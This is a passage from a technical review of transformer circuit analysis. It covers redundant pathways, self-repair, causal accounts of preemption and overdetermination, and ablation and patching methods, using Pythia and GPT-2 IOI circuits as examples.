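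The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M did so only 30–67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret. In the larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, using about 3% to 12% of the edges on average. Removing a circuit's edges from the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest.

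### How pruning chooses between redundant edges

In the earlier example of S and T, ACDC kept the edge from only one of them, and the order of testing determined which one. Small differences between prompts can also determine which edge is kept. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC removed an edge if the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rose by less than 0.00063.

Suppose ACDC always tests S first. On common words, removing S raises the divergence by 0.0006, so ACDC discards S and keeps T. On rare words, removing S raises it by 0.0007, so ACDC keeps S. Removing T then raises it by only 0.0005, so ACDC discards T. A difference of 0.0001 therefore produces two circuits with different edges, although the model uses both edges on both kinds of words.

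To test whether the varying edges were borderline cases like these, Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with a refined version of EAP, the gradient-based method. A circuit of 2,000 edges would ideally contain the 2,000 highest-ranked ones. Of the edges that appeared in only one condition, 59–84% ranked too low to qualify, compared with 20–32% of the edges that appeared in all five.

| Model | Average edges per circuit | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
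|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 409 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 1,407 | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 3,581 | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 915 | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,277 | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped 1–3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference in every model. Most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency, since two extractions from the same band in Pythia-1.4B already differed in more than half of their edges. These overlaps are still far above chance, which is about 1.4% for two random circuits of that size in Pythia-1.4B.

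In the four larger models, rarer words generally gave larger circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 2,567 edges for the rarest band of words and 2,024 for the most common. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has special machinery for rare words. The paper calls this mistaken impression "phantom specialization".

### Running each circuit on the other bands

The researchers ran every circuit on the prompts of the other conditions to test whether rare and common words needed different mechanisms. If they did, a circuit extracted using prompts with one kind of word should do badly on prompts with the other.

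| Model | Circuit on its own condition | Circuit on the other conditions | Edges common to all five conditions, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 39% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 90% | 62% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 95% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 86% | 12% |

Circuits lost only about 2–3 points on average on unfamiliar conditions, but the difference was larger in Pythia-1.4B. Its circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A simpler explanation than specialization is that the rare-word circuits are larger and leave out less of what the model needs. If the circuits were specialized, each kind should do best on its own words, but the rare-word circuits did slightly better on common words than the common-word circuits did (92.1% against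 90.7%).

The paper also reports a "transfer efficiency" of 81–97%. This compares the gain from adding one condition's additional edges to the common edges on other conditions with the gain on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, these gains were 73.3 and 75.6 points, respectively. The paper defines additional edges as those found in only one condition, but its figures don't fit that definition. In all five models, the common and additional edges together score exactly as well as the whole circuit, so the test apparently added every edge outside the common set. It therefore shows that whole circuits transfer well, but doesn't isolate the edges unique to one condition.

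A circuit's remaining advantage on its own condition is small (1.6–2.9 points) but statistically reliable in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it disappears when they fill the cut edges with zeros. The result with zeros is weak evidence for the three largest models, because their circuits then get almost nothing right. When they used averages instead, the advantage in those models was about 5–7 points but varied too much to be statistically significant, so a little real specialization remains possible.

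Two circuits with similar accuracy can also succeed on different prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits either both succeeded or both failed on 78–93% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right 92% of the time would agree on 85% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. After correction for chance, agreement ranged from about zero to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical successes and failures.

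### A core that most circuits share

The edges common to all five conditions do worse in larger models, and on their own they score only 12% in Pythia-1.4B. Keeping the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions instead recovers at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model with more than 70M parameters.

The strict core can lose many useful edges by chance, as the intersection of Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits did. If each extraction independently had an 80% chance of keeping a useful edge, only 33% of these edges would appear in all five conditions, but 94% would appear in at least three.

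The strict core still contains most of the expected copying mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer. Between 57% and 82% of the core's edges appeared in all three extractions, compared with about 1% of the edges unique to one condition. Many of the unique edges involve heads that attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text or spread their attention widely. But cutting all the edges of the start-marker heads lowered the circuits' accuracy by 67 points in Pythia-160M and 19 points in Pythia-410M, with similar losses in every band.

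Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) also found helpers around a core, in a more controlled setting. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, they trained small attention-only transformers on two-hop induction, in which the model looks up one token, finds the token that followed it, and then looks that one up too. They broke the trained weights down into simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position", and removed those that didn't affect performance. The remaining circuits contained the necessary actions plus a few "aiding" ones, which raised accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. Two circuits could therefore share a core and differ only in their aiding actions, although this study did not compare repeated extractions from one model.

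### Keeping edges or keeping components

The strict core's 12% comes from edge-level evaluation, in which only the selected edges carry their normal values. In the less strict source-level evaluation, any component with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all of its outgoing edges. If the search selected 3 of a head's 40 outgoing edges, an edge-level test would keep those 3 and a source-level test would keep all 40.

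In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scored 12.4% at the edge level and 97.4% at the source level, a difference of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this difference inflation because the source-level score includes the effects of connections that the search had rejected.

The 85 points apply to the strict core, which is an incomplete circuit. The complete Pythia-1.4B circuits already score 88% at the edge level, so they have much less room to improve. The source-level score is a reasonable test of whether certain components are enough for the task, but it can't support a claim about particular edges. It would also hide most of the differences between circuits that use the same components with different connections, as many of Chen and colleagues' circuits do.

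### Swapping internal states

The researchers also tested whether the full model represents the answer in the same way for all bands. They ran it on one prompt and replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band. At the best layer, the output changed to the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Using two prompts from the same band changed this rate by at most 0.4 points.

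This is weaker evidence than it appears. In three of the five models, the best layer was the last one, so the prediction depended only on the inserted vector and the model had to give the answer it would have given to the second prompt. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, only two layers remained after the swap. Those results suggest that the late layers can read an answer from any band, but they don't show that the earlier layers found it in the same way.

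In Pythia-1.4B, intermediate predictions settled about seven layers later for the rarest words than for the most common ones. The extracted circuits show nearly the same timing as the full model, and the paper treats the delay as a difference in timing within one mechanism. The cause of the delay is still unclear.

### Could the tests detect a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last token, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. The researchers used only the six in which ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse.

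The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone, while repeated extractions for the same rule overlapped by 79%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two rules that give different answers and depend on different kinds of components. The excluded seventh model would have been a harder case because its memorized rule also used attention.

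The main pattern also held on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Another 75 circuits had a transfer efficiency of 94–99% across the three bands the researchers could match for word length, and the edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But rarer words didn't consistently give larger circuits, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four of the five models, so those two features of the copying results are not general effects of word frequency.

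The transfer test on the copying task had an 80% chance of detecting an own-condition advantage of 1.3–2.6 points, depending on the model. This estimate treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they come from only three sets of prompts. Averaging could also hide specialization that affects only a few prompts.

Other differences could be too fine for these circuits to show. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still have the same circuit. In a separate check, the bands used positions in very similar but not identical ways. A head could also send different features through the same edge for different words, but the study did not test this.

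### What "same mechanism" means here

In this study, two circuits count as the same mechanism if each works on the other's prompts, if a shared set of edges is enough for both, and if the model can use internal states from either kind of prompt. None of these tests requires the circuits to take the same steps, so the tests could miss two redundant mechanisms that both run on every input.

Suppose again that S and T each carry a sufficient signal, and that every extraction keeps one of them. A circuit with either one works in every band, so transfer is perfect. The five extractions must keep one of the two at least three times, so the majority core always contains a working signal, even if S and T belong to separate mechanisms. Unless all five extractions keep the same one, the strict core contains neither, which would fit its collapse in Pythia-1.4B. The swap test would also succeed, because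 both signals lead to the same answer.

The removal results limit how separate such mechanisms could be. Removing one circuit left no other route working, as with Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits, so either the routes share something essential or the circuits contain parts of both routes. A shared route could still contain duplicate components.

Ablations of induction heads suggest that this kind of duplication is common. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a model's five main induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its copying ability, depending on the model, but never all of it. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing six heads from Pythia-410M cut its accuracy on an induction test by 43%, and accuracy reached about zero only after the removal of eight to eleven heads. (The intact model scored only 3.7% on that test, so the percentages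 start from a low base.)

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with a model having several independent pathways but don't establish that such pathways exist. They write that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits would provide specific evidence. One could remove the edges unique to one circuit from the full model, separately remove those unique to another, and then remove both sets together. If removing both did far more damage than expected from the separate removals, the two sets of edges would be backing each other up.

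## When two circuits count as equally correct

When two circuits each reproduce a model's behaviour, calling both correct could mean that each is sufficient to produce the behaviour on its own, that both operate in the intact model, or that they implement different algorithms for the same task. Most redundancy experiments test sufficiency, so the other two claims need separate evidence.

A circuit can be sufficient even if its components are inactive in the intact model. In the toy example with components A and B, the circuit {B} reaches 90% of the model's score when it runs alone, yet B writes nothing in the intact model. Active components may also be insufficient on their own, since two components can both contribute to every answer when neither could produce it alone. Two circuits with no edges in common may still follow the same algorithm, if each copies "Mary" with a different head.

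### What each case supports

| Case | Enough alone? | At work in the intact model? | Different algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backup heads on IOI | Mostly | Partly | Little sign of it |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads on IOI | Not shown | Yes | Yes, for one step |
| Low-overlap circuits for IOI | Yes, judged by accuracy | Not shown | Probably, for the three-edge circuit |
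| Copying circuits in Pythia | Yes | Not shown | No evidence |

The backup heads are mostly enough to preserve the answer, and weaker opposition from the negative heads also helps. Most of the backup heads can copy names, so they look more like extra copies of one step than a second algorithm.

In IOI, there is better evidence of two active routes at an earlier step, where duplicate-token heads and induction heads locate the repeated name in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a larger example from Dutta and colleagues, who studied Llama-2 7B as it reasoned step by step. Several pathways wrote the answer at the same time, drawing on different parts of the text: the question, the worked examples, and the reasoning the model had already produced. This is evidence that the pathways were active in parallel, but it doesn't by itself establish that each would be enough on its own.

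If the three-edge circuit for IOI works by counting names, a search can extract an algorithm that the model itself does not use.

Comparing components can't settle whether two algorithms are the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found that one name-mover head can carry different internal signals on different IOI templates while keeping its general role. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which map true/false inputs to true/false outputs. They found several error-free circuits per network, several valid interpretations per circuit and several algorithms that fitted the same network. These numbers grew steeply with network size.

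### Preemption and overdetermination

The usual way to test whether something caused an outcome is to check whether the outcome would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and an ablation experiment applies it to a component. The test fails when causes are redundant, and philosophers distinguish two ways this happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second would have fired if the first had not, but sees the first pull the trigger and holds back. The dictator would have died even if the first assassin had not fired, so the shot that killed him fails the but-for test. This is a case of preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines as a situation where two routes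 could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates and something prevents the other from doing so.

In overdetermination, two assassins shoot a dictator and either bullet alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so the but-for test counts neither shot as a cause of his death. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory based causation on this kind of counterfactual dependence, thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Intuitions about which input to an OR gate "really" explains its output may be no more reliable.

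Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies both ideas to neural networks and classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. In the toy examples, A preempts B, while S and T overdetermine the output of G. The classification fits backup heads well but fits the hydra effect less well, because much of the compensation in Chinchilla came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, rather than from a second mechanism producing it.

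Mueller adds that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. Removing A has an effect of 0.3 because B writes 2.7. If B wrote 3, removing A would have no effect and the experiment would miss both. Even with an effect of 0.3, A may be missed, since circuit searches usually discard components whose effect is below a threshold. Mueller makes this point about thresholds in reply to the objection that an all-or-nothing puzzle about causation shouldn't matter because causes in a neural network come in degrees. Each component must still be either included in the finished circuit or left out.

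### Holding some facts fixed

To explain why the first assassin is the killer, people point out that the second one never fired. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, turns this into a formal test. An event $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. There are other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ would have prevented $\varphi$.
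3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

$X$ can be one variable or several. If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

In the assassin example, let $W$ be the fact that the second assassin did not fire. If we hold $W$ fixed, the dictator survives when the first assassin doesn't fire, so the first assassin's shot is a cause of the death. The second assassin's taking aim is not a cause, because the death doesn't depend on it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

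*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* applies the same definition to a loan refusal. Changing only the applicant's gender would not have got her the loan, because she would then have failed a credit check. But she had not actually failed one, and if we hold that fact fixed, changing her gender reverses the decision. Her gender was therefore a cause of the refusal, while her credit score was not.

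For A and B, the outcome is that the output exceeds 1. Removing A while holding B at its actual value of 0 takes the output from 3 to 0, so A is a cause. B writes only 0 or 2.7, and changing it from 0 to 2.7 can't lower the output, so B is not a cause. Removing A while holding B at 0 is also how an experimenter measures A's direct effect, which is −3. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the underlying idea as asking whether the outcome would depend on a candidate if one ignored the backup process.

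Lewis reached the same conclusion by a different argument, which also has a parallel in transformers. Once the first assassin's bullet is in flight, the second assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Similarly, B can't respond to anything that happens after its own layer, so if an experimenter subtracts A's contribution from the residual stream after B has read it, the output loses all 3 units.

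Holding facts fixed doesn't make S or T a cause on its own. If S is removed while T's signal is held at its actual value, G still writes 3. Removing both signals stops G, but removing only one does not, so under Halpern's definition S and T together are the cause and each is only part of it. Their direct effects don't show this contribution, because neither writes anything towards the answer itself.

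The definition is also more flexible than a direct-effect test, which freezes everything else. Suppose an earlier component R supplies both S and T. Testing R's path through either one while the other stays frozen shows no effect, but removing R with nothing frozen stops G. Halpern uses such a case against an earlier definition by Christopher Hitchcock, which tests one path at a time. Path patching one route at a time would miss R for the same reason.

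### When freezing gives the wrong answer

In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. The man survives. With the poison held fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so under the definition the antidote caused his survival. That seems wrong, since the antidote only neutralized poison that would not have been added without it.

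The same structure appears when one component cancels another. Suppose P writes 3 and N cancels it by writing −3, so the output is 0. Removing P leaves the output at 0, because N then writes 0. Removing P while holding N at −3 changes the output to −3, so P seems to contribute 3 units, although N would not have written −3 without P.

Halpern's remedy is to discount scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as an assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. This helps less in a transformer, because the model would never by itself reach a state where N opposes an absent signal or one where B stays inactive after A is removed, yet freezing gives the right answer in the second case. A researcher therefore needs to know what the frozen component was doing. Freezing an inactive backup isolates the active route, whereas freezing a counterweight preserves opposition that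 would otherwise have disappeared.

### How the choice of outcome creates redundancy

Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

Whether additive contributions look redundant depends on how one defines the outcome. In an example of Halpern's, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. These amounts stay fixed while the amount needed to kill the fish varies. If it is 120 kilograms, each company is a cause by the but-for test. If it is 80, only the larger polluter is. If it is 50, the deaths are overdetermined.

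Accuracy on IOI works like a very low threshold on the logit difference. Suppose one component adds 2 to the logit difference, another adds 1.5 and nothing else matters. Removing either one clearly lowers the logit difference but doesn't change accuracy, because the model still prefers "Mary". Judged by accuracy, each component is therefore sufficient and neither is necessary.

Chen and colleagues judged their IOI circuits by accuracy, so some of the redundancy they found may be of this kind. The redundancy is still real, because either component is enough if someone only needs the model to choose the right name. But the two components write different outputs, so they are redundant only with respect to that choice.

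### The union of all pathways

One way to handle redundancy is to include every pathway in the circuit, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires. The best argument for doing so is that it lets us predict what happens when a component is removed. Someone who knows only about A will expect the toy model to fail without A, and that prediction will be off by 2.7. Anyone who plans to edit a model or remove a capability needs to know about {A, B} to predict the result correctly.

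Actual causation supports the union for parallel parts, since S and T jointly cause the answer, but not for a dormant backup, since B plays no part in causing the intact model's answer. The two approaches also define minimality differently. Halpern's third condition excludes whatever is inessential in the actual situation; without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. Wang and colleagues' criterion keeps a component if it matters after some set of other components is removed, so it includes backups.

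It is also hard to know when a union is complete. Even the 26-head circuit for IOI is incomplete. The union of Chen and colleagues' 20 low-overlap circuits already covers nearly a quarter of the graph, and another search could add more. An explanation of that size may better predict the effects of ablations, but it loses much of the simplicity that made circuits attractive.

### One pathway for the answer, another for its robustness

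Nobody would list the second assassin among the killers, but his presence explains why the plot was likely to succeed. This suggests that A explains the toy model's answer, while B explains why the model would still give that answer without A. On this view, both explanations are complete because they explain different facts.

In the toy example, the explanation of the ordinary answer is easy to separate from the explanation of its robustness, because B is either silent or active. On IOI, individual backup heads belong to both explanations, because they already contribute about a third as much in the intact model as they do without the name movers. That third helps explain the ordinary answer, and the increase helps explain its robustness. The explanation of robustness must also include the negative heads, which are not backups.

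The division is even less clear if later heads respond gradually to the name movers, as Ahmad and colleagues found for most of the heads they tested. These heads should write slightly more for "Mary" whenever the name movers write slightly less, which would reduce differences between prompts even in an undamaged model. They would then help explain why the answer is stronger on some prompts than on others, which is part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

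Even so, this position handles dormant backups better than the others, because it separates the observation that B can do the job from the observation that A does it.

### One valid realization among many

Chen and colleagues argue that a circuit is "one valid realisation among many" and that researchers should stop calling any circuit *the* mechanism for a task. They still consider circuits meaningful because each one has causal effects on the behaviour. Their best argument is that their two IOI circuits both passed the usual tests of sparsity, sufficiency and necessity, so preferring one would require a further reason.

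The toy example gives such a reason. {A} and {B} both have 100% accuracy, but only A is active in the intact model. Chen and colleagues regard their circuits as active too, and the history of Halpern's definition helps explain why their tests can't show this.

The original version, which Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001, allowed one to set other variables to values they did not actually have, as one does when running a circuit with the rest of the model set to zero. With that freedom alone, the second assassin counts as a cause, because the death would depend on him if the first had not fired. Halpern and Pearl therefore also required that the outcome still occur when events along the candidate cause's own path are set back to their actual values. The second assassin fails this test because his gun did not actually go off.

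The corresponding check for a circuit is to run it alone but give its components the outputs they have in the intact model. A still writes 3, so it passes. B goes back to writing 0, which removes the answer. The three-edge circuit should also fail, because head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. The result is hard to guess for the two larger circuits, since many of their components probably behave differently when the rest of the graph is set to zero.

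Passing this check would be much stronger evidence that a circuit is one of several the model actually uses. A circuit that failed would still be of interest as an example of something the network could do.

### Many samples of one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task, but they attribute the variety to the search. This can happen even with just A and B. If the search discards any component whose removal lowers performance by less than 0.5, it will keep whichever of the two it tries to remove second.

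The best evidence for this position is that circuits transfer between rare and common words. But {A} and {B} would also pass a transfer test. Calling them samples of one mechanism is reasonable if "mechanism" means the kind of step performed, such as copying a name, but misleading if it means the route that produced the answer, because the model used A, not B.

Transfer also depends on the range of prompts. On standard IOI prompts, the three-edge circuit and a circuit built on name movers both usually choose the indirect object ("Mary"), even when the names are changed. A test that changed only the names would therefore probably class them as one mechanism. Prompts that repeat "Mary" should separate them, because counting the names no longer favours either one. The copying study changed the words but not the structure of the prompt, so its evidence for a single mechanism is weaker for changes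 of structure than for changes of vocabulary.

### Disagreements about facts and about questions

In the toy example, we know every value under every removal. People can still disagree about whether B belongs in the explanation, but they would be disagreeing about what the explanation is for.

| Position | Question it answers | Answer for A and B | What would count against it in a real model |
|---|---|---|---|
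| Union of all pathways | How will the model respond to any removal? | {A, B} | Further removals that the union predicts badly |
| Answer and robustness | What produces the answer, and what protects it? | A produces it, B protects it | Backups that do much of the ordinary work |
| One realization among many | Which subgraphs can do the task? | {A}, {B} or both | Circuits that depend on outputs the intact model never produces |
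| Samples of one mechanism | What kind of computation does the task need? | One step, available in two places | Circuits that disagree on new kinds of prompt |

Halpern accepts this kind of dependence on the question. In one example, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire. In the simplest model, they are jointly the cause. Adding variables for how the fire started (by lightning alone, by the match alone or by both) makes each a cause by itself. If the only added variable is whether the match acted alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern defends this by arguing that the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about. A researcher studying a transformer has less choice because its wiring is known, but still decides whether to work with heads, edges or neurons and whether to score logits or accuracy.

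Other disagreements are about facts. Chen and colleagues hold that their circuits operate side by side in the intact model, while Bayat Makou and colleagues hold that their own circuits don't reflect different computations. Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers. The two claims are compatible because a model could run several copies of one computation at once.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why circuits differ. The search may be unstable, so that repeated runs select different edges; several minimal subgraphs may work equally well; or the model may contain several independent pathways. They consider their evidence direct support for the first two, but only consistent with the third. Similarly, two IOI circuits with different edges can each produce the right name, but nobody has shown that GPT-2 small uses both when it processes an ordinary sentence.

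## Testing and wording an ablation-based circuit claim

If removing a component barely changes the output, the model doesn't need that component as long as everything else stays in place. The component may still normally contribute to the output, because other components may have compensated for its removal. Several further tests can help distinguish these cases, and they differ in how much work they require and what they miss.

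### Damaging one run and restoring another

A researcher can copy one component's output from a corrupted prompt into a normal run and see whether the model still answers correctly, or copy one output from the normal run into the corrupted run and see whether this restores the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods noising and denoising, and stress that they are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a component is necessary while the others work normally, whereas denoising tests whether it is enough to restore the answer while the others remain corrupted.

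AND and OR gates illustrate the difference between corrupting and restoring signals. Component H is an AND gate, which writes the answer only when it receives signals from both U and V. Corrupting either signal stops H, but restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Component G is an OR gate, which needs a signal from only S or T. Corrupting one signal has no effect while the other is intact, but restoring either one is enough for G to write the answer. The table also includes the dormant backup from the toy example, in which A writes 3, and B writes 2.7 only when A is removed.

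| Arrangement | Noising finds | Noising misses | Denoising finds | Denoising misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (H needs U and V) | U, V, H | – | H | U, V |
| OR (G needs S or T) | G | S, T | S, T, G | – |
| Dormant backup (A and B) | A, at 0.3 of its 3 units | B | A, at all 3 units | B |

The last row assumes that nothing in the corrupted prompt makes A or B write the right answer. Restoring A then shows A's full contribution, because B stays inactive while A is present. Denoising can therefore correct the underestimate of a primary component, but neither method finds the backup.

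Denoising also tends to find only part of a chain. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron uses both words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer, because that output already includes the head's effect. Restoring only the head's output does not bring back the answer, so denoising alone would find the neuron but miss the head.

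### Searching in both directions

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this asymmetry to sort a circuit's edges, running one search with noising and another with denoising. It classifies edges that only noising finds as AND edges, edges that only denoising finds as OR edges, and edges that both find as ADDER edges, whose contributions add together.

The researchers applied this to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks: IOI, completing a date with a later year, and grammatical agreement. As a check, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

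Removing the combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The improvement was largest for EAP. This makes sense because EAP estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it finds no OR edges, while the other two methods usually keep one edge from each OR gate.

The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. The table gives the reduction in the average number of edges by which two IOI circuits differed:

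| Search method | 1,000-edge circuits | 5,000-edge circuits |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 127 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 509.5 |

Two 1,000-edge circuits can differ by as many as 2,000 edges, so even a reduction of 89.6 edges is modest. The paper reports only the reductions, not how much variation remained.

The researchers acknowledge that faithfulness did not clearly improve. Their theory predicts this, since one edge from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the intact output. They also use the weaker measure of completeness, which checks only that the model fails once the whole circuit is removed.

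The method roughly doubles the computation a search needs. If the two circuits differ much in size, it mislabels many additive edges as AND or OR. Combining noising and denoising also misses a fully dormant backup, because each misses it alone.

### Gradient estimates and cancelling effects

Ablating components one at a time takes a separate run for each. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each ablation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects for all components.

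Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. One is that attention can be saturated. If a head already places nearly all its attention on one word, a small change has almost no effect, although a large one might. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

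The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Removing A in the toy example has a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of +2.7, for a total of −0.3. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by just 10%, the estimated total is −3 + 2.97 = −0.03, a tenth of the true value. (This can happen only if B responds gradually. If B switched on abruptly, the gradient in the intact model would show no response from B, and the estimate would be the full −3.)

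Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_\ell\right|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. In a 12-layer version of the toy model, blocking B's layer gives −3, blocking A's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives −0.03. The average is (3 + 10 × 0.03)/11 = 0.3, so A no longer looks negligible. (The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence.)

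GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the passes share intermediate results. In a test on Pythia-12B, it corrected three especially serious misses among the neurons. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation account, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts.

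Attribution patching estimates the total effect of an ablation, so even a perfect estimate would be subject to self-repair. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this and expect GradDrop to offset it partly, but GradDrop is not enough to find backups. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, this gradient-based score reached an AUC of only 0.665 on the IOI backups. When they instead compared gradient scores with and without the name movers, the AUC rose to 0.938, almost the same as for their co-ablation score. Removing the primary components first evidently matters much more than how one estimates the effects.

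Kramár and colleagues also offer a statistical check for missed components. It ablates random subsets of the components outside the top-ranked group to put an upper limit on the largest individual effect among them. The check assumes that effects are roughly additive, which is not true of redundant components, so a low limit doesn't rule out backups.

### Choosing a replacement value

No replacement value prevents self-repair, but some create more misleading side effects than others. Li and Janson compared several methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This changes little besides the information of interest, but it requires a suitable altered prompt for every task. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of components on IOI matched the counterfactual ranking.

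| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

Zero ablation does worst, as it did in Rushing and Nanda's test of repair by normalization. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that maintaining performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Its explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components into unfamiliar states.

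Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, has the highest rank correlation. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. Large damage under optimal ablation is therefore strong evidence that a component matters, but small damage is weak evidence that it doesn't, since the chosen constant may activate backups.

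Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute, because the researcher has to find the constants by gradient descent. ACDC and EAP can't use it directly, since the best constants change with every candidate circuit.

Freezing the normalization divisors at their values from the intact run takes almost no extra work and removes one source of false repair. Backup heads and counterweights can still respond to the ablation.

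Path patching can separate those responses by changing what one component receives while the others receive the original signal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A writes to the output itself, and B reads A and amplifies or cancels its signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement. Testing a few chosen paths takes little compute, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can't test them all in a large model.

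### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They varied whether they ablated whole components or edges, used mean or resample ablation, and ablated at every token position or spared the positions that the circuit specifies. Depending on these choices, the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

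Wang and colleagues described particular edges at particular positions, so the version of the test that specifies both edges and positions matches their hypothesis best. The median score on that version was well over 100%. Two seemingly minor details also affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and it was much higher when the researchers averaged the individual prompts' percentages instead of dividing one average by the other.

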